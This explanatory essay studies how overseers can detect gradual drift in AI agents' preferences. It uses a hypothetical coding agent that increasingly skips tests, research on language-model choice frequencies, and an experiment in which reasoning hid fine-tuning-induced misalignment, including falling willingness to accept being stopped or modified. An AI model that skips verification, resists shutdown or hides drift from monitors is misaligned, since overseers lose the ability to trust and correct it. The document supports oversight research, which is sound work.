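A change in curvature can mislead an overseer, as a change in temperature can. If faster test software let the agent find most faults in the first few minutes, the returns to testing would diminish more steeply, and a rise in ρ from 1 to 1.5 would look like ten weeks of drift. The overseer therefore has to track these returns as well as the time spent on testing.

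### The case for spreading effort

*We Can Do Better Than Argmax* argues for something like a proportional policy. Gavin, who credits the idea to a colleague named Jan, posted it on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. "Argmax" means putting everything into the top-ranked option. Gavin objects that this wastes resources once returns diminish, neglects exploration, and leads to *flickering*, where small changes in information cause wasteful jumps between two options of similar value. He reports having seen people lose years to such jumps. He proposes spreading people and money over several causes in a softmax-like way, starting at a high temperature and lowering it as the community learns.

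Gavin says the "analogy to formal methods is inexact", and that readers could substitute "all-in" and "smooth" for the technical terms. He also accepts that argmax would give the same spread if people applied it to the whole allocation and counted diminishing returns, personal fit and limited room for funding. So where returns diminish, an agent will spread its effort without a special rule if it accurately accounts for what that effort achieves.

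An objector in the post's question-and-answer section says that softmax has "lots of moving around" at low temperatures and turns into argmax at high ones, and so doubts that it stops flickering. The objector has the temperatures backwards, but the doubt is still a good one, and Gavin admits that the post is vague here. He replies that individuals need not keep switching if everyone accepts that some people should work on the second- and third-ranked causes.

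Softmax reduces flickering if it sets the share of time spent on testing, but not if it sets the odds of testing at all. Suppose the coding agent's gap fluctuates between −0.1 and 0.1. With linear value, the agent swings between a full hour of testing and none, while with ρ = 1 its testing time changes by three minutes. But a softmax agent that draws afresh on each task switches between running and skipping the tests about every second task, so it flickers more than an argmax agent. Inertia is another remedy, and Gavin notes that the funder Open Philanthropy built some into its pledges. Engineers do the same with a *deadband*, a range around the target in which the controller does not change its setting. A deadband of 0.5 on either side of zero would stop the flickering, but it would also delay the deterministic agent's switch until week 35.

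Lowering the temperature T over time is sensible for a community that is learning, but a bad idea for an agent whose drift people want to see. If T fell from 1 to 0.5 over the first 15 weeks while the gap rose from −3 to −1.5, the log-odds would be −3 at both the start and the end, so the overseer would see no change.

The commenters' doubts were mostly about how people would use the argument. One thought it seemed right in theory but feared that readers would take it as a reason for fewer people to work on AI alignment, when more were needed. Another thought that too large a fraction of effective altruists were already working on it. Both could accept softmax and still disagree, because the rule doesn't determine an allocation until someone supplies the values and the temperature.

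### Language models asked to divide something

Language models can show a graded response when researchers change their dispositions directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct divide $100 with an anonymous player. They compared the model's internal activity under prompts describing it as generous and as selfish, then pushed its activity along that difference while it answered a neutral prompt. Stronger pushes towards generosity moved the amount given steadily towards an equal split, while stronger pushes towards selfishness moved it steadily towards nothing. In a trust game, the same generous push raised the model's average investment from 16.4% of its money to 43.2%, and the reverse push lowered it to 2.8%.

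Part of this smoothness may come from the measurement. Zhang and colleagues averaged the valid amounts among the model's ten most likely next tokens, weighted by probability, instead of recording a single answer. A model that answered only 0 or 50, with gradually shifting odds, would produce the same smooth average as one that named every amount in between. An overseer who received one answer would see a gradual change only with the second model.

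Rounding also hides small changes. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) asked four GPT models to build investment portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. Without web search, between 89% and 100% of the percentages were multiples of five, although the prompt didn't require it. When the models had to search the web first, this fell to between 63% and 69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for GPT-4o. If the coding agent rounded its share of other work to multiples of five, an overseer would see 5% until week 5, 10% until week 11, and nine small jumps over the whole drift to 50%, which is still much better than one large jump. Ross and Lo also found that the client's stated risk tolerance largely determined the portfolios, while income and other relevant facts contributed little, so a share can respond well to one consideration and hardly at all to another.

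Other dispositions respond less smoothly. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes similar pushes on five traits. The effect on autonomy and deference grew steadily until the model's behaviour collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate pushes made performance worse and strong ones produced a different kind of behaviour. An agent that drifted in this second way would not show a simple trend, even if its designers intended one.

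An overseer would also do better to measure how the coding agent divides its time at work than to ask it to divide an imaginary hour. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated models' preferences from 15 established tests and found that these estimates did not consistently predict behaviour in three games where private and group interests conflict. Estimates from one game did help predict behaviour in the others.

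### Actions that resist scaling

When an all-or-nothing choice recurs, the agent can switch between the options on a fixed schedule, for instance by skipping every twentieth test run. This gives a steadier signal than random skipping, but anyone who works out the schedule will know which code goes untested.

In other cases an intermediate amount exists but is worse than either extreme. Rubella vaccination is a documented example. The disease is usually mild, but infection early in pregnancy can cause miscarriage or severe birth defects. Greece began vaccinating one-year-olds around 1975 without a policy for reaching most of them, and coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999, *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece*). This slowed the virus enough that more unvaccinated girls reached childbearing age without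 the immunity that infection gives. In Athens, the proportion of pregnant women who were susceptible rose from 11% in 1980 to 36% in 1990–91. An epidemic in 1993 left 25 babies with confirmed congenital rubella, probably the most in Greece since 1950, and at least seven of them died.

Greece had no systematic surveillance of rubella, so the history is a reconstruction. *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee* (Lambach, Silal and colleagues, 2024) says this "paradoxical effect" may have occurred in Greece and Costa Rica. It adds that mathematical models predict the effect and that higher coverage prevented further cases in both countries. The dangerous range of coverage also varies, as the traditional safe level is 80%, but newer modelling for Nigeria puts the minimum at 76% or less in every state.

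A proportional policy that drifted from full coverage to none would pass slowly through the dangerous range. Similarly, renaming a function in half the files that use it breaks a program that would have worked with either name throughout. In such cases, choosing randomly between doing the whole task and doing none of it is safer, because it gives a graded signal over many decisions without leaving any task half done.

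Outcomes can also jump when effort changes smoothly. In a note published with the article by Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, Abi Berger explains that a disease dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and that keeping measles below this level in Britain takes about 95% vaccine uptake. When uptake of the combined measles vaccine fell by just 5%, experts predicted a new epidemic. The coding agent could cross a similar threshold if its security checks came last and finished only after 45 minutes of testing. Between weeks 19 and 20, with ρ = 1, its testing time would fall from 45 minutes to just under 44, and the security checks would stop finishing. An overseer could see this coming by tracking testing time, but not by counting security failures. The overseer would have to correct the agent by week 19, long before the preference gap changed sign.

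The hardest case is an activity whose returns do not diminish. If returns increase for both activities, perhaps because each needs a long set-up, the best choice is always to do only one of them. Splitting effort can be wasteful in milder cases too. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports attempts to improve the software around a language-model agent with a fixed number of trial runs. Spreading 64 runs evenly over four components raised the score from 0.642 to 0.657, which could easily be chance, while 32 runs on one component raised it to 0.761. The figures are noisy, since 64 runs on that component reached only 0.724, but an agent with these results would have reason to concentrate its effort.

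Designers can impose a smooth rule anyway. *ACCT* (2026) divides a limited number of context tokens this way among a language model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. Each head's allocation follows a logistic curve in a learned score because the rule maximizes the total score plus an entropy term. The paper notes that this allocation is optimal for the budget rule's objective, not necessarily for the task.

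Such a rule would make the coding agent do worse by its own values. With linear value and an imposed share of x = w, it would lose w(1 − 2w) of value per hour, which is about 5% of the best attainable value in week 0 and 17% around week 21. Any later training that rewarded the agent for getting more of what it values would push it back towards all or nothing. The designer would have to protect the rule from that training or check regularly that the response was still smooth.

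## Checking that a language model's choice frequencies reflect its preferences

Most AI agents run on language models, which have no list of option values that a designer could feed into a softmax rule. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, and it chooses whether to run or skip the tests in the same way. Suppose a coding agent of this kind skips 9 of 200 test runs. An overseer can infer a preference gap of −3 from that figure only if the skip rate rises with the agent's preference for skipping. The skip rate might instead depend on which option the prompt lists first, or on habits from training.

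### Fitting a scale of values to repeated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They usually put each question ten times and in both orders, and turned the answers into a frequency for each pair. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of softmax in which the value of outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). It predicts that x beats y with probability

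P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution.

The fit improved with the size of the language model. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The values of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also changed little across seven languages, and when the question came after long software-engineering logs.

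This is good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, but weaker evidence that how often they choose an outcome reflects how strongly they prefer it. When scoring the fit, Mazeika and colleagues counted only which outcome a model chose more often, so choosing it 51% of the time counted the same as 99%. Larger models also answered more decisively, which leaves fewer of the intermediate frequencies that an overseer needs.

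Some of those intermediate frequencies came from models favouring one answer label, not from random choice. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked option A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into 50%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret them as the models' way of expressing indifference, and averaging did improve the fit. But a coding agent with this habit would jump from skipping no test runs to skipping half of them, and then jump again to skipping all of them.

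Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the strength of preferences more directly. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax rule turns the logits into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is exactly a random utility model, with the logit as the token's value and the sampling temperature as the scale of the random error. But the proof holds for any logits, including meaningless ones, so whether they reflect preferences is a question for experiment. Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between two investment portfolios by writing a single token, "A" or "B", and checked whether the log-odds followed

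κ(Δμ − βΔR),

where Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR the difference in a measure of risk, β the model's aversion to risk, and κ the number of logits per unit of value.

In the seven models whose logits were available, this formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the log-odds. For five proprietary models, the fit had to be estimated from repeated answers and was looser, with a pseudo-R² (a comparable measure for yes-or-no data) of 0.43 to 0.89. All 12 models favoured a portfolio that was better on both return and risk. They also passed a continuity test, but the close fit to the formula is better evidence of a graded response. The continuity test only required the preference to reverse somewhere on the way from a worse portfolio to a better one, so a model that switched abruptly would also have passed.

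The scale κ acts as an inverse temperature, and it ranged from 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B. If one portfolio had an advantage worth one percentage point of return, Llama would choose it 51% of the time and Gemma 81%. An overseer therefore can't compare skip rates between two models, or two versions of one model, without measuring κ for each.

The layout of the options also affected the models' choices. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the 12 models gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. Buchanan and Foster cancelled this bias by swapping the options and combining the two results. If the coding agent's prompt added a fixed bias of 2 in log-odds toward running the tests, and nobody corrected for it, the agent would skip only 12% of test runs in week 30 and wouldn't skip 50% until week 50. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both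 of the others also changed the odds between the original two. For Gemma 4 31B, the score on this test corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in log-odds, equivalent to 27 weeks of drift at a temperature of 1. Softmax keeps the odds between two options the same only if their logits stay the same, and a longer prompt changes the logits.

### Cycles, coin tosses and competing rankings

Both studies fit a single scale of values to each model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one scale is enough. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. If a single scale with equal noise on every item explains the choices, their frequencies must satisfy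 *strong stochastic transitivity*. For example, a model that picks i over j 70% of the time and j over k 80% of the time must then pick i over k at least 80% of the time.

The models broke this condition more than chance would explain, even when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order of the question fixed. The average shortfall beyond chance ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

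The test does not quite rule out the Thurstonian model, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose A has an average value of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, while B and C have almost fixed values of 1 and 0. B then beats C almost every time but A beats C only 69% of the time, even though the average values give a single ranking of A, B, C. But this kind of noise can't produce a full cycle like GPT-OSS's. Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles in their largest models, and the largest model in the later study had only 35 billion parameters, so size may explain part of the disagreement.

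Chawla and colleagues propose an account with two parts. The first is a coin toss. Models often declined to choose between hard options or said that they were picking at random, so the account has them toss a fair coin with probability α and otherwise follow their values. For the coding agent, the skip rate would be

p = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

Even a small α would make an overseer's forecast inaccurate. With α at 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the agent would skip 9.3% of test runs in week 0 and 15.7% in week 10. An overseer who drew a straight line through the log-odds would expect the gap to reach zero in week 38, eight weeks after it actually would.

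The second part is a mixture of rankings, in which the model draws one of several internally consistent rankings for each choice and then follows it, subject to noise. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five on the car dilemmas. In most cases, the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. Some of the rankings seem to reflect confusion rather than values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

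If a model does have more than one preference ranking, a rising skip rate could have a different cause. Suppose the coding agent always tests under one ranking and always skips under another. A skip rate of 12% would then mean that it uses the second ranking on 12% of tasks, not that its preference for testing has weakened to a gap of −2. A rising rate would still be worth acting on, but the softmax formula would give the wrong gap.

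### Asking a model to be random

Language models are bad at following instructions about how random to be, so telling an agent to skip the tests on 5% of tasks, for example, may not avoid these problems. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to produce a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability, 100 times at each of 101 probabilities. The average error was about 20 percentage points, whereas a coin weighted to the stated probability would be off by about 3 through chance. For Llama 3.1 70B, the error was 25 points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, but 12 when it gave the probabilities of both outcomes. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

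Errors like these can make a system easier to attack. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who always chose the least protected server would succeed 75% of the time against a perfectly random guard, but between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server on 70% of calls and another on 30%, and almost never inspected the other two. In separate tests on Qwen models, changing the temperature did not solve the problem, and at very high temperatures the models often failed to answer in the required form.

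These experiments test whether a model can match a probability that somebody else has chosen, so a model could fail them and still skip tests more often as its preference for skipping grew. But a designer who wants an exact softmax rule should let a program make the random draw. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could use a supplied random number to pick one of ten digits with the right frequencies. In the coin-flip study, a program proposed each 0 or 1 and the model decided only whether to accept it, which cut Llama's average error from 20 points to 6.

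Letting the agent write its own code for the draw is riskier. When Gemini models did this, the code often returned the same number on every call, apparently because the software environment reset its random number generator each time. Even with a working generator, the model has to supply a probability that reflects its preference.

### Random wording and random decisions

The temperature setting makes a model's tokens random, but not necessarily its decisions. The coding agent could describe its plan in 200 different ways in a week and still run the tests every time.

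The opposite can also happen if the agent reasons before it acts. Its overall skip rate is

P(skip) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(skip | reasoning),

where the sum runs over all the lines of reasoning it might follow. Suppose 5% of them end in a decision to skip, after which the agent almost always does what it decided. The overall rate is 5%, but an overseer who reads the probability of the final token will see nearly 0% on most tasks and nearly 100% on a few. For this reason, Gu and colleagues counted answers in their main tests instead of reading token probabilities after the models had reasoned. Buchanan and Foster avoided the problem by using models that answered at once with a single token. Their close fit may therefore not carry over to an agent that deliberates for many steps.

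Many actions also have no token of their own. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, and a coding agent can skip the tests by never issuing the command to run them. An overseer should therefore count decisions, ideally over independent runs from the same starting point. A high temperature or a wide variety of wording is not evidence that the decisions vary.

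### How training removes the spread

Training can turn a graded preference into a fixed choice. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, where 51% of people prefer the first and 49% prefer the second. If a reward model reproduces this split exactly, the first answer's reward is higher by ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. A language model that only maximizes reward will then give the first answer every time, because sometimes giving the second would slightly lower its average reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which training almost completely erases a minority preference.

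Penalizing the model for moving away from a reference policy can preserve some of the spread. If the reference gives both answers equal probability, the first would appear 51% of the time at a penalty coefficient β of 1, 60% at 0.1 and 98% at 0.01. But if the reference gives one answer 99% of the probability, the trained model will still give that answer about 99% of the time at a β of 1, whichever answer people slightly prefer. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the reference model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses were often close to 0 or 1, perhaps because longer responses are much less probable than shorter ones.

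Suppose developers reward the coding agent only slightly more for running the tests than for skipping them, and training includes no penalty. The agent will end up running the tests every time, and an overseer might mistake this for a strong preference.

Models' answers can become much less spread out after this kind of training. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit without letting them reason first. Two base models, which had only learned to predict text, gave each digit between 5% and 14% of the probability. After further training, one of the corresponding models put 66% of the probability on a single digit and the other put 69%. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found that the entropy of a model's outputs fell during reinforcement learning.

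Tomihari attributes the loss of spread to the fact that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples. When a response earns a positive reward, the update makes its tokens more likely. Part of this effect carries over to other prompts, because the model represents different texts in similar ways. In two small models, the average similarity between these representations was above 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The model thus becomes more confident in tokens it already tends to produce. This can't fully explain the loss of spread, because if every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the updates for that prompt cancel on average, as rarer answers get a larger push each time they come up. There must also be a difference in rewards, which can be as small as 0.04, or chance variation in a small batch.

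Developers can try to preserve the spread by changing what they train for. Xiao, Li and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with one based on entropy, so that in theory the optimal model chooses responses according to a softmax of their rewards. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the average divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. That is still large, since a model that always gave a response to which the reward model assigned a 21% chance would have the same divergence. In one setting, the average response also became nearly twice as long. Tomihari mentions a 2025 method by Chung and colleagues, deviation-weighted preference optimization, that also aims to keep outputs diverse. Tomihari's own method, which trains the model's final layer first, speeds up learning but makes the model more confident, so it would probably make gradual changes in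 preferences harder for an overseer to see.

Buchanan and Foster chose a risk attitude, calculated the log-odds it implied for each pair of portfolios, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce those odds. The model's choices matched them closely. A designer could train a coding agent to follow a softmax rule in the same way, but only for values the designer can write down. Later training could also make the agent stop following the rule.

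### People also vary their answers

People don't always give the same answer either. In experiments by the economists Agranov and Ortoleva, 71% of participants changed their answers when asked the same question several times in a row. They did so almost only on hard questions, where neither option was clearly better, which is roughly what a softmax rule predicts. But Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found people randomizing even when one option was plainly better, so someone who occasionally chooses the worse option isn't necessarily close to indifferent.

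Likewise, an AI coding agent that skips 5% of test runs may just be following an epsilon-greedy rule. The portfolio experiment does not rule this out, because it counted a model as choosing well if the model gave the better portfolio a probability above 50%. A model could pass while choosing the worse portfolio 40% of the time.

### A test before relying on the frequencies

Before relying on a model's choice frequencies, a designer can test them on choices whose differences in value are known. For the coding agent, the designer could write seven versions of one task that differ only in how long the tests take, from a minute to several hours. Skipping the tests should become more attractive as they get longer, so the agent should skip them more often. The designer then runs each version 200 times in separate sessions, with the same settings and tools the agent will have when deployed, and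 counts how often it skips the tests. Half the runs should list the options in the opposite order, and the wording should vary too.

The table gives the expected number of skipped test runs out of 200 if the seven versions produce gaps from −3 to 3. The fourth column shows an agent that always picks the first option listed when the gap is from −1 to 1.

| Gap d | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax with 10% coin tosses | First option when close | Deterministic |
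|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 24 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 54 | 58 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | tie |
| 1 | 146 | 142 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 176 | 169 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 191 | 181 | 200 | 200 |

The counts never fall in any column, so the designer has to check that they rise at every step. For the softmax agent, chance would reverse the two lowest counts in fewer than 1% of tests. The designer can identify the agent in the fourth column by looking at the two orders separately, because it skips all or none of the close cases depending on which option comes first. To detect coin tosses, the designer can add a version in which skipping is plainly wrong, for instance because the tests take a second and often find serious faults. If the agent still skips 5% of the time, the designer should allow for that floor when estimating the gap.

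The portfolio results suggest two more checks. The designer can offer two identical options to measure how much position affects the model's choice, and add a useless third option to see whether the odds between the first two change. The designer needs to repeat the whole test after every model update, because training can change the effective temperature without changing any preference. The test compares different tasks at one moment, so a model could pass it and still change its choices abruptly as a preference drifts over time. Kaplan has examined this possibility in a separate experiment.

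## An experiment in which the same drift looked gradual in one setting and sudden in another

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan tested how small a change in a language model's behaviour a set of test questions can detect. Kaplan shifted two models by known amounts and counted the bad answers each gave. When one of the models answered immediately, it gave steadily more bad answers as the shift grew. When it reasoned before answering, it seemed unaffected over most of the range and then changed near the end. In both settings, the model picked its words at random, with a sampling temperature of 0.7.

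### Drift of known strength

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason at length before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. The training data were correct and subtly harmful answers to 6,000 medical questions. Kaplan trained separate versions of each model, varying the share of harmful answers, or dose, from 0% to 100% while keeping the questions and amount of training the same.

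Each version then answered questions on other subjects. The main set tested self-interest by checking whether the model turned down resources, access or influence that its task did not require. It had 30 questions, each phrased six ways, and every version answered all 180 twice. A separate language model classified the answers. An answer counted as aligned only if the model turned the offer down, so hedging counted against it.

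Kaplan measured drift from the version trained only on correct advice, not from the original model, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the data are harmless. For example, Llama's refusal rate on 35 harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice alone.

### A steady decline and a late step

The table shows how much the share of aligned answers on self-interest changed, in percentage points. The last column shows how far Qwen's internal activity shifted, as a share of its shift at a dose of 100%.

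| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning off | Qwen, reasoning on | Llama | Internal reading, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 | 0.0 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning off, the share of aligned answers fell from 88% at a dose of zero to 45% at a dose of 100%. The loss of about 5 points at the 25% dose could be chance, but the larger losses at higher doses could not. The log-odds of an unaligned answer rose roughly in a straight line, as a softmax agent's would. They were −1.97, −1.59, −0.98, −0.30 and 0.21 at doses of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. An overseer who fitted a line to the first three figures would have expected unaligned answers to become the majority at a dose of about 102%, and they did so at about 92%.

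When Kaplan compared the 75% version with the 0% version, about four-fifths of the variation came from the models answering the same question differently on different tries. This trend therefore did not come mainly from different questions flipping at different doses.

With reasoning on, the same versions of Qwen showed no detectable change up to a dose of 75%. Alignment then fell by about 9 points at 90% and 12 at 100%. Suppose the coding agent skipped tests as often as the 75% version gave unaligned answers. With reasoning on, it would skip about 9 of its 200 test runs a week, the same number as the softmax agent skips in week 0, before any drift. If its operator then switched reasoning off to save money, the agent would skip about 85 a week with the same weights.

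The late step is steep, but it does not take unaligned answers from never to always. Between the 75% and 90% doses, the log-odds of an unaligned answer rose by about 1, roughly three times as fast per percentage point of dose as with reasoning off. Kaplan tested no dose between those two and trained only one version at 90%.

The models' medical advice followed the same pattern. With reasoning off, Qwen gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions at the 25% dose and 54% at the 100% dose. With reasoning on, the rate never exceeded 7%. Llama behaved more like Qwen with reasoning off, but it was tested at too few doses to show whether it changed gradually. Risky financial advice also shifted Llama by 41 points on self-interest.

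Even with reasoning switched off, not every disposition changed smoothly. Qwen's willingness to accept being stopped or modified fell by less than 3 points up to the 50% dose, too little to detect, then by 10 points at 75% and 20 at 90%. An overseer who tracked only that disposition would have detected the drift much later.

### How precise the measurements were

A flat stretch is only informative if the test could have detected a change. To find out how much readings vary by chance, Kaplan compared each version's two sets of answers. Both sets came from the same version, so the true difference was zero. The measured difference was typically about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and little from the model that scored them, so asking more questions would improve precision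 more than using a better scorer.

Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, but between 6.5 and 11 for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. The test looks most precise in the setting that hid the drift partly because the drift is measured in percentage points, and percentages vary less when nearly all answers are aligned. In log-odds, the detectable changes are about 0.7 with reasoning on and 0.6 with it off, equal to six or seven weeks of the coding agent's drift at a temperature of 1.

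At the 75% dose with reasoning on, the data are consistent with a true change of at most about 3 points in either direction. Kaplan measured these doses on different rented servers, which could shift a reading by up to another 3 points. The flat stretch could therefore include a small drift, but not one of 30 points.

Rare behaviour requires many more replies to measure. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and published rates for open models are often below 1%.

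### Measurements inside the model

Kaplan also looked for drift in the models' internal activity, using code from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). For a trait such as power-seeking, the method compares a model's activity under prompts that encourage the trait with its activity under prompts that discourage it. The difference gives a direction. The method then measures how far a fine-tuned model's activity has moved along that direction, averaged over 115 neutral prompts.

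In Qwen, the power-seeking reading (last column of the table) tracked the behaviour with reasoning off. Most of the change in the reading happened before the behaviour with reasoning on changed at all.

The reading has a serious weakness, though. Training on correct advice alone shifted it without making the model's behaviour less aligned on self-interest, and the harmful answers then added a shift only about half as large. Someone who saw only the total shift could tell that Qwen had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. The readings from two training runs on the same harmful data also differed by 16% of the full shift, so the reading at the 25% dose is hardly distinguishable from noise.

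An earlier OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found an internal signal at an even lower share of bad answers. It also fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples and varied the share that were bad. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for insecure code, but an internal feature associated with toxic characters became clearly more active at only 5%. Kaplan's power-seeking reading had not changed at 7.5%, so how early an internal signal appears depends on what the overseer measures.

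### Why reasoning hid the drift

Kaplan capped the number of tokens Qwen could write before its answer, and found that very little reasoning hid most of the drift at the 75% dose. The drift on self-interest was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with 256 tokens, which were usually too few for the model to finish its reasoning. Longer reasoning made little further difference. At the 100% dose, 256 tokens halved the drift from 40 points to 20, and a substantial drift remained however long the model reasoned.

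Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with filler. He first tried a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the answers were then about the trip. Repeated dots, or a repeated sentence about thinking carefully, did not distract the model like this. With either, the drift at the 75% dose was about 15 points, compared with 23 without reasoning and 5 with the model's own reasoning. It is uncertain whether filler helps, because only one of four comparisons clearly showed a benefit.

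The reasoning looked about as aligned as the answers. At the 75% dose, Qwen reasoned to an unaligned position and then gave an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. This is evidence against deliberate concealment, although Kaplan had validated the scoring model on answers, not reasoning.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. One is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed how Qwen answers directly more than how it answers after reasoning. Even a row of dots might then move it back towards its usual behaviour in reasoning mode. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about safety, and finds that they lose part of the improvement when their reasoning is off. In both studies, training had its clearest effect in the mode where it took place. Kaplan suggests fine-tuning on the same harmful answers with reasoning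 included, to see whether the drift then shows in both modes.

Another possibility is that deliberation restores some of the influence of the original safety training, which would explain why the model's own reasoning worked better than filler. But Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign of such an effect when four reasoning models decided whether to refuse requests. Switching reasoning on left the decision unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts, and three of the four models tended to comply more, with both harmful and harmless requests. However, these models had not recently acquired a bad inclination from fine-tuning, as Qwen had, so their reasoning had less to correct.

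The remaining explanation is a ceiling effect. Reasoning made every version of Qwen more aligned, including the one trained on correct advice, which left less room for differences. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the result. With reasoning off, the log-odds of an unaligned answer rose by 1.68 between doses of 0% and 75%. With reasoning on, 3.4% of answers were unaligned at the 0% dose, so the same rise in log-odds would have lowered alignment by about 12 points, but it fell by only about 1 point. At the 25% dose, though, the same calculation gives a fall of 1.5 points, which the test could not have detected.

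Reasoning also did more than make Qwen more decisive, which is all a lower temperature would do. At the 100% dose, Qwen gave unaligned answers 55% of the time with reasoning off and 16% of the time with it on. A lower temperature strengthens whichever answer is already more likely, so it could produce this drop only if Qwen had been nearly evenly split on most of the questions.

### Random answers without an early signal

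Random sampling reveals a change in preferences only if the change affects the probabilities that the model samples from. With reasoning on, Qwen's probabilities hardly changed until the dose was very high, so taking more samples at the same temperature at lower doses would only have confirmed that little had changed. The softmax rule has the same limit. A designer can make the coding agent's skip rate depend on its preference gap, but the rate will depend on the gap after the agent has reasoned.

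The test with reasoning on accurately showed what Qwen would do in that setting at the 75% dose, and for an agent that always reasons before it acts, that is arguably the behaviour that matters. But a tester who saw only that result would have had no sign that a slightly higher dose, or a switch to direct answers, would make the model noticeably worse. Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning both on and off, and reporting the setting with the result.

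By that standard, one of Kaplan's negative results is incomplete. Kaplan put 100 earlier medical exchanges into the original Qwen's conversation, written as if the model had given the answers itself. When all 100 answers were harmful, the model's score on self-interest stayed within 1 point of its score after correct answers. But Kaplan ran the test only with reasoning on, the setting that had hidden the effects of fine-tuning, so it may have missed drift caused by a bad history in the prompt.

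The way Kaplan handled long reasoning may also have exaggerated the flat stretch. In the main experiments, if Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made Qwen answer, the experiment detected a drift of about 4 points at the 75% dose.

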